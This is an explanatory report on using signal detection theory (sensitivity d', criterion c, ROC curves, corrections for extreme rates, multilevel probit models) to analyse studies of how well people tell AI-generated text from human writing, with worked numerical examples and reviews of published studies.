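# Signal detection analysis of human judgments of AI-generated and human-written text

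## The rating task and why percent correct misleads

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides between two possibilities on uncertain evidence, such as whether or not a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. It separates how well the observer can tell the two cases apart from how readily the observer gives one answer rather than the other. An ordinary accuracy score combines the two. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers have shown people a text and asked whether it was written by a human or a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Most of them report the percentage of correct answers, but two groups of readers with the same percentage can differ a great deal in skill.

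### The task

In the basic experiment, researchers gather texts whose origin they know, remove anything that would reveal the source, shuffle the texts and show them to raters one at a time. Raters label each text "human" or "AI" and often rate their confidence. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, ran a typical version in urology. For each of fifteen published studies, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each generate a new abstract from the anonymised manuscript. They also relabelled the section headings of the original human abstracts so that heading style would not reveal the source. Eight urologists read all 60 abstracts, original and generated, and marked each one "Human", "AI" or "Unsure", which gave 480 judgments.

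Psychologists, computer scientists, education researchers and a surprising number of doctors run such experiments. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that covered text, images and voices. The raters included surgeons reading fellowship applications, lecturers reading imitation thesis excerpts, consumers reading restaurant reviews and two expert poets. Ramos traces the studies to worries about disinformation, academic integrity and personal statements that applicants did not write. Hack and colleagues raise a further fear in medicine, that undisclosed AI text will carry unverifiable content into the literature. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, shared several of these concerns but mainly wanted to know why some people are much better at the task than others.

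Percent correct is the usual measure in this work. Ramos included a study in the review only if it yielded a proportion of correct classifications, and these proportions range from 28% to 100%.

### Four outcomes

Each judgment has four possible outcomes, because a rater can be right or wrong about either an AI-generated or a human-written text. Researchers who use signal detection theory call one category the signal and the other the noise. In this report, AI-generated text is always the signal and human-written text is the noise, a technical label that implies nothing about the quality of the writing.

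| | Rater answers "AI" | Rater answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM wrote the text | Hit | Miss |
| A human wrote the text | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of AI texts that a rater calls AI. The false alarm rate is the share of human texts that a rater calls AI. Ashby and Wenger (2023) point out in *Statistical Decision Theory* that each row holds only one independent number. The right-hand column is therefore redundant, since a rater who hits 80% of the AI texts must miss the other 20%. Neither rate is much use alone, because someone who labels every text "AI" has a perfect hit rate but no skill in telling the two kinds of text apart.

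Some papers use other names for the same rates. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave their raters 30 human and 30 AI articles and reported the hit rate as the "true positive rate" and the false alarm rate as the "false positive rate". Other papers give accuracy separately for each kind of text. Accuracy on AI texts is then the hit rate, and accuracy on human texts is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

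### Three raters with the same score

Suppose that three people each judge 100 AI texts and 100 human texts.

| Rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Percent correct | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| C | 99% | 59% | 70% | 2.10 | −1.28 |

Raters A, B and C each classify 140 of the 200 texts correctly. A has 80 hits and 60 correct rejections, B has 60 and 80, and C has 99 and 41. Any rater whose hit rate exceeds the false alarm rate by 40 percentage points scores 70% on a balanced set, but the mix of errors can vary. A wrongly labels 40 of the 100 human-written texts as AI-generated, B mislabels 20 and C mislabels 59, while C misses only one AI text.

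The last two columns are calculated from the two rates. Sensitivity (d', pronounced "d-prime") measures how far apart AI and human texts lie in the rater's impression of them. A value of 0 means that the rater cannot tell them apart. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence the rater needs before answering "AI". A negative value means the rater leans towards answering "AI", and a positive value means the rater leans towards "human". This lean is called response bias.

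On this reading, A and B are equally good at the task. The same person could produce both results on different days, one when feeling suspicious and the other after a warning about false accusations. C is nearly twice as sensitive as either of them but loses most of that advantage by answering "AI" on very little evidence.

The distinction affects how one would improve a mediocre score. If C kept the same sensitivity but gave up the lean, C would score about 85%. A and B would gain almost nothing from the same correction, ending up at about 71%, because the quality of their evidence limits them. Advice to be stricter could therefore raise C's score considerably, but A and B would have to learn to notice things in the texts that they now miss.

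### The evidence and the criterion

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the underlying model with the example of a foggy street. You hear what may be footsteps, smell a trace of perfume, see a vague outline ahead, and have to decide whether someone is there. The theory assumes that the brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it also varies between occasions when the truth is the same, partly because the fog shifts and partly because nerves respond inconsistently to the same input.

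A reader with a suspect text is in much the same position. When Hack and colleagues asked their urologists what had made them suspect AI, they mostly cited generic wording and a lack of concrete clinical detail. Such clues give the reader a noisy overall impression of how AI-like an abstract is, because many humans write generically and an LLM can include plenty of detail. The GPT-5.5 abstracts in this study contained about twice as many numerical values as the human ones.

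Each text can be placed on a horizontal line that runs from not at all AI-like on the left to very AI-like on the right. Two overlapping bell curves of equal width show how often texts fall at each point on the line, with human texts in the left curve and AI texts in the right. The distance between the curves' peaks is d', measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for a bell curve's width.

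The criterion is a vertical line on this picture. The rater answers "AI" to every text to the right of the line and "human" to every text to the left. The hit rate is the portion of the AI curve to the right of the line, and the false alarm rate is the portion of the human curve to the right of it. Both rates rise as the line moves left and fall as it moves right. Moving the line doesn't move the curves, so d' does not change.

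The value of c is the distance from the marker to the point halfway between the peaks. A and B have the same pair of curves, but A's marker is 0.29 to the left of halfway and B's is 0.29 to the right. C's curves are much further apart, but C's marker is to the left of the human curve's peak, so C answers "AI" even to an ordinary-looking human text.

The observer controls the criterion, unlike the fixed threshold of sensation that earlier psychologists had assumed, below which a person notices nothing. Ashby and Wenger describe the criterion as a choice that depends on how good or bad each of the four outcomes would be and on how common signals are. The main evidence they give for the model is that, in thousands of applications, changing the strength of a signal has mostly changed d', while changing the rewards for different answers has mostly changed the criterion. Either change will usually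 alter percent correct, so a researcher with only that figure cannot tell which has occurred. Ashby and Wenger's argument concerns sensation, and applying it to text requires the reasonable assumption that impressions of prose follow this pattern as closely as impressions of lights and tones do.

A lean toward one answer cannot produce a negative d', because it moves the marker for all texts alike. This matters for raters who score below chance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of language models as judges of authorship, explains that a negative d' indicates that human texts look more AI-like to the judge than AI texts do.

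### Origins

Ashby and Wenger trace the terms "hit" and "false alarm" to radar and sonar work in the Second World War, when an operator might have to decide whether a possible enemy submarine justified a depth charge. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed the theory in the 1950s, with Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall working out the mathematics of ideal detectors and Wilson Tanner applying it to psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, used it to study people trying to spot a light against a uniformly lit background. David Green and John Swets gathered the early work into a textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, adopted the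 principle that anyone who faces a probability of error faces a problem in decision theory, which includes a reader guessing whether a person or an AI wrote an essay.

### Reading published scores

Chein and colleagues found that their participants correctly identified 57% of the texts: 61% of the human ones and 53% of the AI ones. In signal detection terms, the hit rate was 53% (AI texts called AI) and the false alarm rate was 39% (human texts called AI). Participants had a slight ability to separate the two kinds of text (a mean d' of 0.40) and a modest bias towards answering "human", which raised their score on human texts and lowered it on AI texts. Chein and colleagues also attribute the difference to this bias, so the percentages alone don't show that people recognise human writing better than AI writing.

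The urology results show the same pattern. The reviewers correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, so the hit rate was 49.3% and the false alarm rate was 37.6%. Pooled over all reviewers, these rates give a d' of about 0.30 and a c of about +0.17. In their discussion, Hack and colleagues compare an "overall accuracy of 49.3%" with the scores of earlier studies, but 49.3% is only the hit rate. I think the usual way of reporting misled them. The same hit rate would indicate rather good discrimination if the false alarm rate were 5%, but none if the false alarm rate were also 49.3%.

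The false alarm rate also makes their comparison between models easier to interpret. The urologists labelled 40.0% of Claude's abstracts and 56.8% of GPT-5.5's as "AI", compared with 37.6% of the human abstracts. They saw the abstracts in one mixed, unlabelled sequence, so they could not apply different standards to Claude and GPT-5.5. The gap between the models must therefore come mostly from how AI-like their abstracts seemed. Hack and colleagues similarly reject a general habit of guessing "human" as the explanation.

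*How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from 390 Japanese participants. Each participant rated seven LLM texts and one public comment by a human on a seven-point scale from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like". The researchers then reduced each answer to correct or incorrect, counting the midpoint, "neither", as incorrect. Under this rule, a participant who called every text AI would score 87.5%, while one who always answered "neither" would score zero. Because each participant saw only one human text, an individual's false alarm rate can only be 0% or 100%. Zaitsu and colleagues accept some loss of information in exchange for a simpler analysis.

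Undecided answers don't fit naturally into any of the four outcomes, and researchers handle them in different ways. Hack and colleagues left out their 14 "Unsure" responses, then repeated the analysis counting them as wrong and found little change. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which concerns AI and human teammates, also excludes "Not sure" answers from its signal detection analysis.

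On a balanced set with no undecided answers, a score of 50% correct means that the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, so d' is zero however strongly the rater favors one answer. Percent correct therefore identifies chance performance correctly in this case, but it is hard to interpret when performance is above chance or the set is unbalanced.

### Sensitivity in medicine, and results with the opposite coding

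Many of these studies appear in medical journals, where "sensitivity" has a different meaning. Landy notes that in the evaluation of diagnostic tests, "sensitivity" means the hit rate and "specificity" means the rate of correct rejections. By that definition, A is more sensitive than B, at 80% against 60%, but in signal detection theory they are equally sensitive. This report uses "sensitivity" only in the signal detection sense and calls the medical measure the "hit rate".

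The choice of signal also varies between papers. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a hit is a human voice judged human, and a false alarm is an AI voice judged human. Either choice of signal is valid, but it affects the hit and false-alarm rates. If human texts are the signal, rater A, who judges 60% of the human texts and 20% of the AI texts to be human, has the same hit and false-alarm rates as rater B above. Swapping the signal leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. A negative c in the voice study means a bias towards answering "human", and it becomes positive when converted to the coding used here.

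## How sensitivity and bias are estimated

Researchers can calculate d' and c from a hit rate and a false alarm rate with two short formulas in a spreadsheet. Both formulas assume the two equal bell curves described above. They give poor estimates when a rater has seen only a few texts, or when researchers average over raters who set very different criteria.

### From two rates to d' and c

If we set the peak of the human curve at zero on the line of evidence and measure distances in standard deviations, the AI curve peaks at d'. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of the human curve above the criterion, which is at position k, and the hit rate, H, is the share of the AI curve above k.

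Getting from these shares back to distances takes a function called z. It converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Excel calls the function NORM.S.INV, and the statistics language R calls it qnorm. Applied to the two rates, it gives

z(F) = −k

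z(H) = d' − k

Subtracting the first line from the second removes k:

**d' = z(H) − z(F)**

The point halfway between the peaks is d'/2, so the criterion lies k − d'/2 to the right of it. Adding the two lines and rearranging gives that distance:

**c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2**

Take an invented rater who judges 40 AI texts and 40 human texts.

| | Answers "AI" | Answers "human" | Rate of "AI" answers | z |
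|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 AI texts | 30 | 10 | H = 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 40 human texts | 16 | 24 | F = 0.40 | −0.25 |

Here d' is 0.674 + 0.253, or about 0.93, and c is −0.21. The rater can tell the texts apart moderately well and leans slightly towards answering "AI". Percent correct is 67.5%.

Eighty judgments give only an imprecise estimate of d'. The usual large-sample approximation puts its standard error at about 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.50. A difference of 0.3 in d' between two such raters is very weak evidence that their sensitivities differ.

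Papers report bias in different ways. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) note that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, so a positive value means a bias towards "yes". Others report β, the ratio of the signal curve's height to the noise curve's height at the criterion. The natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d', so readers can calculate c from β and d'. Stanislaw and Todorov consider it an advantage of c that, unlike β, it is unaffected by changes in d'.

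Research on lie detection uses the same layout as research on AI text, with true and false statements in place of human and AI texts. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed fourteen lie detection experiments, with 2,349 respondents and 32,776 judgments, and found percent correct and sensitivity almost perfectly correlated, as one would expect if few respondents leaned strongly toward answering "true" or "false". In such data, d' will rank raters much as percent correct does. Converting to d' matters more when groups lean differently.

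### Rates of 0% and 100%

In many studies, each rater sees only a few texts. If a rater sees five AI texts and five human texts, identifies all five AI texts correctly and mistakes one human text for AI, the hit rate is 1 and the false alarm rate is 0.20. Then z(1) is infinite, because the normal curve extends forever to the right and no point on it has the whole curve to its left. This makes d' infinite too. A false alarm rate of 0 causes a similar problem, because z(0) is negative infinity.

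The infinite value is not a realistic estimate, because a rater who catches 80% of AI texts in the long run will catch five out of five about one time in three.

The standard fix, the log-linear correction, adds half a text to each of the four cells, which adds one text to each row total. The corrected hit rate for this rater is 5.5/6, or 0.917, and the corrected false alarm rate is 1.5/6, or 0.25. These give a d' of 2.06 and a c of −0.35. An older fix, the 1/(2N) rule, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of texts the rate is based on, and leaves other rates unchanged.

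| Result on five AI and five human texts | d' with no correction | d' with log-linear correction | d' with 1/(2N) rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hits, 0 false alarms | infinite | 2.77 | 2.56 |
| 5 hits, 1 false alarm | infinite | 2.06 | 2.12 |
| 4 hits, 1 false alarm | 1.68 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two corrections by simulation. He simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials for observers with known d' and criteria from very strict to very lax, repeating each combination 10,000 times. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true d'. On average, it always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d' of 3, a strict criterion and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average of 3.12 and the log-linear correction 2.98. Estimates were least accurate when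 criteria were extreme. For an observer with a true d' of 1 who answered "yes" to 95% of the noise trials, the 1/(2N) estimate after 100 trials averaged 0.56.

Proponents of the log-linear correction apply it to every rater, including those with no extreme rates, so that all raters are treated the same way. For the rater with 40 texts of each kind, it lowers d' only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.90. The correction matters much more with ten texts in total, where changing one hit to a miss lowers the corrected d' from 2.06 to 1.35.

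The correction also limits how high d' can go. The maximum is 2.77 for a rater who sees ten texts and 4.28 for one who sees 30 AI and 30 human texts. Two studies whose raters made no mistakes could report very different sensitivities only because one used more texts. Very high values of d' are best read as a sign that sensitivity was too high for the test to measure.

### The forced-choice formula

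In a forced-choice task the rater sees two texts, knows that exactly one is AI-generated, and picks it out. A lean towards answering "AI" cannot affect the result, because every answer names one text as AI and the other as human. The proportion correct is enough to calculate sensitivity:

**d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)**

The √2 arises because the rater compares two texts. The evidence averages d' for the AI text and 0 for the human text, each with a standard deviation of 1. A sensible rater picks the text with more evidence, so the answer is right whenever the AI text's evidence minus the human text's evidence is above zero. That difference averages d'. Variances add when one independent quantity is subtracted from another, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Its average is therefore d'/√2 standard deviations above zero, and z(proportion correct) recovers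 that distance. Multiplying by √2 gives d' on the scale of the single-text task.

The same skill therefore earns a higher percentage on pairs than on single texts.

| d' | Percent correct, single texts, no bias | Percent correct, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

A score of 70% correct corresponds to a d' of 0.74 when raters judge pairs of texts, but 1.05 when an unbiased rater judges single texts. Comparing studies by their published percentages without checking the task can therefore rank them wrongly.

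Landy points out that observers in forced-choice tasks often favour one position, such as the second of two intervals, although researchers sometimes describe these tasks as free of bias. Analysts can account for this by treating the AI text's position as the signal to be detected. If H is the share of "second" answers when the AI text came second, and F is the share when it came first, then d' = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2. A rater who answers "second" 90% of the time when that is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong scores 70% overall. The simple formula gives this rater a d' of 0.74, and the fuller one gives 0.91.

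### Ratings and the ROC curve

An "AI" or "human" answer shows which side of the criterion a text fell on, and a graded answer also shows roughly how far from the criterion it fell. Suppose the rater with 40 texts of each kind had used a four-point scale.

| Rating | AI texts | Human texts | Hit rate at this cutoff | False alarm rate at this cutoff | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, surely AI | 15 | 4 | 37.5% | 10% | 0.96 |
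| 3, probably AI | 15 | 12 | 75% | 40% | 0.93 |
| 2, probably human | 8 | 14 | 95% | 75% | 0.97 |
| 1, surely human | 2 | 10 | | | |

The researcher first counts only ratings of 4 as "AI" answers and calculates the two rates, then does the same for ratings of 3 and above, and again for ratings of 2 and above. Each cutoff acts as a separate criterion, from strict to lax, so a four-point scale gives three pairs of rates from one sitting. The middle cutoff reproduces the original yes-or-no result.

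The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for these pairs and joins the points to the corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). It shows every combination of the two rates that is possible at one level of sensitivity as the criterion changes. A rater with no sensitivity produces the diagonal, where the two rates are always equal. More sensitive raters produce curves that bow towards the top left corner.

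The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Joining the three points of the example with straight lines gives an area of 0.73. Pairing each of the 40 AI texts with each of the 40 human texts gives the same figure, since the AI text has the higher rating in 73% of the 1,600 pairs if ties count as half. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate the area, because the curve bows above them between the points. A smooth curve drawn assuming normal distributions gives about 0.75 here.

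The AUC also equals the proportion correct that the same rater should achieve in a forced-choice task with pairs of texts. This holds whatever the shape of the two distributions, provided that the rater judges each text in a pair as if it stood alone. The AUC puts studies of ratings, single texts and pairs on a common scale. If the two distributions are normal with equal variance, d' = √2 · z(AUC).

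### When the curves have different widths

Human and AI texts may not be equally varied. Essays by forty people may well spread more widely along the evidence axis than forty essays from a single model. AI essays from several models and prompts might spread more widely than the human ones.

Suppose the evidence that a text is AI-generated has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human texts, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for AI texts. A lax rater with a criterion at 0 labels 92% of the AI texts and 50% of the human texts as AI, and the usual formula gives a d' of 1.43. A rater with a criterion at 1 gets 1.00, and a strict one at 1.5 gets 0.79, although all three have the same evidence and differ only in their criteria. If a warning about false accusations moved a group from the first criterion to the third, a researcher using this formula would conclude that the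 warning had made people worse at spotting AI text, when it had only made them less willing to label a text as AI.

Ratings can expose the problem. Apply z to both rates at each cutoff and plot the results. The normal model predicts a straight line, whose slope equals the standard deviation of the human curve divided by that of the AI curve. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and the invented rater above has a slope of almost exactly 1. The texts in the last paragraph would give a slope of 1.43. Sensitivity then needs a measure that allows for the difference:

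AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

Φ is the inverse of z and turns a point on the bell curve into the proportion of the area under the curve to its left. For the same texts, the formula gives an AUC of 0.79 at every criterion.

Stanislaw and Todorov work through a hypothetical set of 75 answers from one person on a six-point scale, in which the noise varies more than the signal. Because of this difference, d' ranges from 0.84 to 1.86 across the five cutoffs. Ordinary regression of one set of z-scores on the other misses the difference because it assumes that only one of the two variables contains error, when here both do. It gives a slope of 0.99, close to the 1 expected if the variances were equal, while a program written for rating data gives 1.28.

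AUC averages over every possible criterion, including ones that no one would adopt. Two raters whose ROC curves have different shapes can have the same AUC but very different hit rates at a false alarm rate of 1%. Rates that low may be the only ones that matter to someone deciding whether to accuse a student.

### Many raters and many texts

A study with two hundred raters has two hundred pairs of hit and false alarm rates. Pooling all the answers to calculate a single pair, then applying the formula once, usually understates d'.

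Pooling responses from raters with different biases can understate d'. For example, two raters could both have a d' of 2, one lax, with a hit rate of 97.7% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and the other strict, with rates of 50% and 2.3%. Pooling their responses gives a hit rate of 73.9% and a false alarm rate of 26.1%, which yields a d' of only 1.28. The function z stretches differences between proportions much more near 0 and 1 than near the middle, so averaging these rates before applying z gives a smaller d' than averaging the z scores. Pooling can instead overstate d' when most hit rates are below 50%. Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling only for people with comparable bias and sensitivity. The d' of 0.30 given earlier for the urologists is a pooled figure, so it may be somewhat low for the typical reviewer.

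Calculating d' for each rater and then averaging avoids this, but each rater's d' is then based on few judgments. With ten texts each, many raters will have a rate of 0 or 1, and the average will depend heavily on how those rates are corrected.

Both approaches also fail to account for differences between texts. Some AI texts fool nearly everyone, and nearly everyone suspects that AI wrote certain human texts. If 500 people judge the same ten texts, a study has 5,000 judgments, but a single clumsy AI text can still shift the result for the whole sample. An analysis that treats the judgments as independent will report a very narrow margin of error. That margin applies only to how well people judge those ten texts, while most readers want to know how well people judge texts in general.

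A regression model can handle all of this at once. Vuorre, in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, sets out the connection, for which he refers readers to a fuller treatment by DeCarlo in 1998. Code each text as x = +0.5 if an LLM wrote it and x = −0.5 if a human did, and model the probability of the answer "AI" as

P("AI") = Φ(b₀ + b₁x)

This is a probit regression. For AI texts, z(H) = b₀ + b₁/2, and for human texts, z(F) = b₀ − b₁/2. The difference between z(H) and z(F) is b₁, so **the slope is d'**, and their average is b₀, so **the intercept is −c**. For the rater with 40 texts of each kind, the model would estimate an intercept of 0.21 and a slope of 0.93, the same values as before.

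So far this is the old calculation in new clothes. The gain comes from adding random effects, which treat the raters and texts in a study as samples from larger populations and estimate how much each population varies:

P("AI") = Φ(b₀ + rater's lean + text's pull + (b₁ + rater's extra skill) · x)

A multilevel model gives each rater their own criterion and sensitivity, and each text its own tendency to attract the answer "AI". The model pulls estimates for raters with few answers, or with no false alarms, towards the group average, so there is no need to add half a text to their counts. The margin of error for d' reflects the number of texts as well as the number of raters.

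*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argued for multilevel models over separate measures for each person. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) made the same case in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* to lie detection researchers, who had long analysed average accuracy. The thesis *Generalized linear mixed modeling of signal detection theory* applied a multilevel model to memory data and found that bias and sensitivity were correlated, especially across items, a pattern that memory researchers rarely report. A word in a memory experiment can have its own d' because it can be old for one person and new for another. An essay can't have its own d' because it has only one origin, but a topic can if the study includes both a human and an AI text on it. The model can then estimate which topics make AI text easiest to spot.

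Differences between texts account for part of the width of the two bell curves described earlier. A model with a random effect for texts removes those differences from the noise, so its slope is in smaller units and is larger than the ordinary d'. If texts vary with a standard deviation of 0.75 on the model's scale, a slope of 1.00 corresponds to an ordinary d' of 1.00/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.80. When a paper reports only the slope, its raters can therefore appear better than raters in older studies who performed identically.

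### "Not sure" and "mixed authorship"

The treatment of undecided answers can change the result more than one might expect.

If raters have a true d' of 1 and no response bias, and answer "not sure" whenever the evidence falls within a quarter of a standard deviation of the criterion, they will give that answer about 17% of the time.

| Treatment of "not sure" | Estimated d' |
|---|---|
| Leave the answers out | 1.20 |
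| Count them as wrong | 0.50 |
| Count half as "AI" and half as "human" | 0.97 |
| Treat them as the middle of a three-point scale | 1.00 |

Leaving out the "not sure" answers removes the hardest texts and makes the rater look better than they are. Counting them as wrong penalises the rater for admitting doubt, and assumes that they would have misjudged every one of those texts. Treating "not sure" as a middle category works because it falls between the other two answers. Landy's example of a five-point scale has a similar category for observers who have no idea. The three answers here provide two cutoffs, and both give a d' of exactly 1.

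This works only if "not sure" means middling evidence. Someone who clicks it out of boredom, or to avoid accusing anyone, tells the researcher little about the text. If a fifth of the answers are undecided, a study should report the results for more than one way of handling them.

"Mixed authorship" is harder to place on the scale because it can mean either that the rater is unsure or that the rater believes the text has both human and AI-generated parts. If the rater is unsure, the response belongs in the middle. But a rater who found one paragraph clearly human and the next clearly generated has strong evidence of both kinds, which a single scale from human to AI cannot represent.

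If the set includes texts that a person wrote with an LLM's help, the researcher needs a third curve for them. The simplest assumption is that this curve lies between the other two. Landy describes the corresponding design from sensory research, in which signals of several strengths share one false alarm rate but each has its own hit rate and d'. Here, the false alarm rate would come from human texts, mixed texts would be the weak signal, and fully generated texts would be the strong signal. Studies that include several LLMs can use the same method, with one d' for each model.

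When models share a false alarm rate, c can differ between them even though the rater's criterion is the same. Suppose that the invented rater, with a false alarm rate of 40%, calls 75% of one model's texts AI and 60% of another's. The values of d' are 0.93 and 0.51, and those of c are −0.21 and 0.00. In both cases the criterion is a quarter of a standard deviation above the average human text. The values of c differ because c is measured from the halfway point between the human and AI curves, and that point shifts when the AI curve is closer to the human one. A study with a shared false alarm rate should instead measure the criterion from the average of the noise, as Landy does, so that this shift is not mistaken for a change in the rater's suspicion.

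### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that impressions of a text vary along one dimension, that they follow bell curves, and that the rater compares them with a steady criterion. The simple formula for d' also assumes that the curves for AI and human text are equally wide. One hit rate and one false alarm rate cannot test these assumptions, since some combination of d' and c fits every possible pair. Stanislaw and Todorov think that researchers should not use d' until they have evidence for its assumptions, preferably from ratings. A study that collected only "AI" and "human" answers cannot meet this strict standard. Its d' is still useful, but small differences in it are not very reliable.

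The shape of the ROC curve provides one test. The main rival to signal detection theory, the high threshold model, holds that an observer either detects the signal, with probability p, or detects nothing and guesses. As the National Academies explain in an account of the two models, this predicts a straight line:

H = p + (1 − p)F

Detection experiments that vary the observer's bias produce a bowed curve instead, which is one reason to reject the threshold model. The four-point ratings above, which were made up to suit signal detection theory, illustrate how the threshold model can fail. Under that model, p should be the same at all three cutoffs, but solving for it gives 0.31, 0.58 and 0.80, while d' stays between 0.93 and 0.97.

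The threshold model is still worth considering for AI text, because some generated texts contain an obvious sign of their origin that a reader either notices or doesn't, such as a leftover sentence in which the chatbot offers further help. In a set with many such texts, part of the ROC curve could be nearly straight, and d' would depend on the criterion.

An unstable criterion is harder to detect. Landy cites evidence that observers' criteria vary even within a block of trials. This variation adds noise to every decision, which lowers the estimated d' just as poor evidence would. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true d' of 1 will look like 0.89. A steady drift in the criterion can also look like fatigue. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their bias changes. A researcher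 whose raters read sixty texts in a row can check for this by estimating d' and c separately for the first and second halves.

The most direct test is to change the bias deliberately and see whether d' stays the same. Raters might judge one set of texts under the instruction to answer "AI" only when they are sure, and a comparable set under the instruction to flag anything suspicious. Half the raters would receive the sets in the opposite order. Changing the proportion of AI texts, or the reward for each kind of correct answer, should have a similar effect. People tend to move their criterion less than the best strategy would require, so the manipulation has to be strong. Stanislaw and Todorov report that, in research on juries, instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed the willingness to convict but not the ability to tell guilty from innocent defendants.

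The test adds two terms to the regression model, a variable for the instruction (coded −0.5 and +0.5) and the product of that variable and x. The coefficient of the instruction, with its sign reversed, is the shift in the criterion. The coefficient of the product is the change in d', which should be near zero. A statistically nonsignificant change is only weak evidence that d' stayed the same, because a small study would miss a sizeable change. The confidence interval has to be narrow enough to exclude a change of that size.

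If d' changes, the instruction may have altered how carefully people read. But if the curves have unequal widths, a shift in criterion would also change the apparent d', as in the earlier example where a stricter criterion cut it from 1.43 to 0.79. Collecting ratings in both conditions would help separate the two explanations, because more careful reading should raise the AUC, while a criterion shift alone would leave it unchanged.

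## Studies in which raters judge one text at a time

Most experiments on AI-generated text use the simplest design, in which raters read one text at a time and decide whether a human or an AI wrote it. In these studies d' is mostly between 0 and 1, though it is negative for some groups of raters. A d' of about 0.4 is common, and at that value an unbiased rater would judge 58% of a balanced set correctly. Raters usually have a slight bias towards answering "human".

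The urology study described earlier used the newest models in this group, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several other papers from 2026 tested much older models.

### Early models and scores near 50%

The best-known result predates ChatGPT. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 participants and 7,600 self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and lodging sites. Customised versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, wrote some of the profiles, and the rest came from real websites. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was still only 51.6% with payment for correct answers and 51.2% with immediate feedback. If half the profiles were AI-generated and participants had no bias toward either answer, 52% accuracy corresponds to a d' of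 0.10.

A d' near zero can mean that raters guess at random, or that they respond consistently to features that have little to do with who wrote the text. Jakesch and colleagues found signs of the second pattern. Their participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Participants treated grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more common in the human profiles. They took family topics and the word "I" as signs of a human author, but these were about equally common in both.

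The texts did contain usable evidence of who wrote them. The researchers asked 1,300 other people whether each profile was nonsensical or repetitive, without asking them to guess the author. A simple rule that labelled a profile "AI" if at least one in three of these readers marked it as either was right 58.8% of the time. An unbiased rater with that score would have a d' of about 0.44. The main participants used the same two cues but gave them too little weight, and they also relied on misleading cues, which cancelled the benefit. A low d' therefore doesn't show that human and AI texts are identical, or that people can't perceive differences between them.

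Jakesch and colleagues then exploited these habits. They trained classifiers on the participants' answers and used them to pick out the AI profiles most likely to pass as human. This selection made the AI profiles look more human than the real ones, without any improvement in the underlying model. New participants called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the real ones and 51.6% of ordinary AI profiles. The hit rate was therefore 34.3% for the selected profiles and 48.4% for the ordinary ones, with a false alarm rate of 48.3%. The computed d' is −0.36 for the selected profiles and 0.00 for the ordinary ones. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this difference, because it would have affected the ordinary profiles too.

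Chein and colleagues obtained a somewhat better result with a later model. They recruited 203 people aged 18 to 34 in the United States, of whom 194 finished the study, and analysed the judgments of 187. Each participant read 48 news items that media organisations, journals and blogs had posted online, and 48 that ChatGPT (version 3.5) had written on matching topics. The texts averaged about 50 words, and the prompts were simple, such as a request for a 30-word headline about heart disease.

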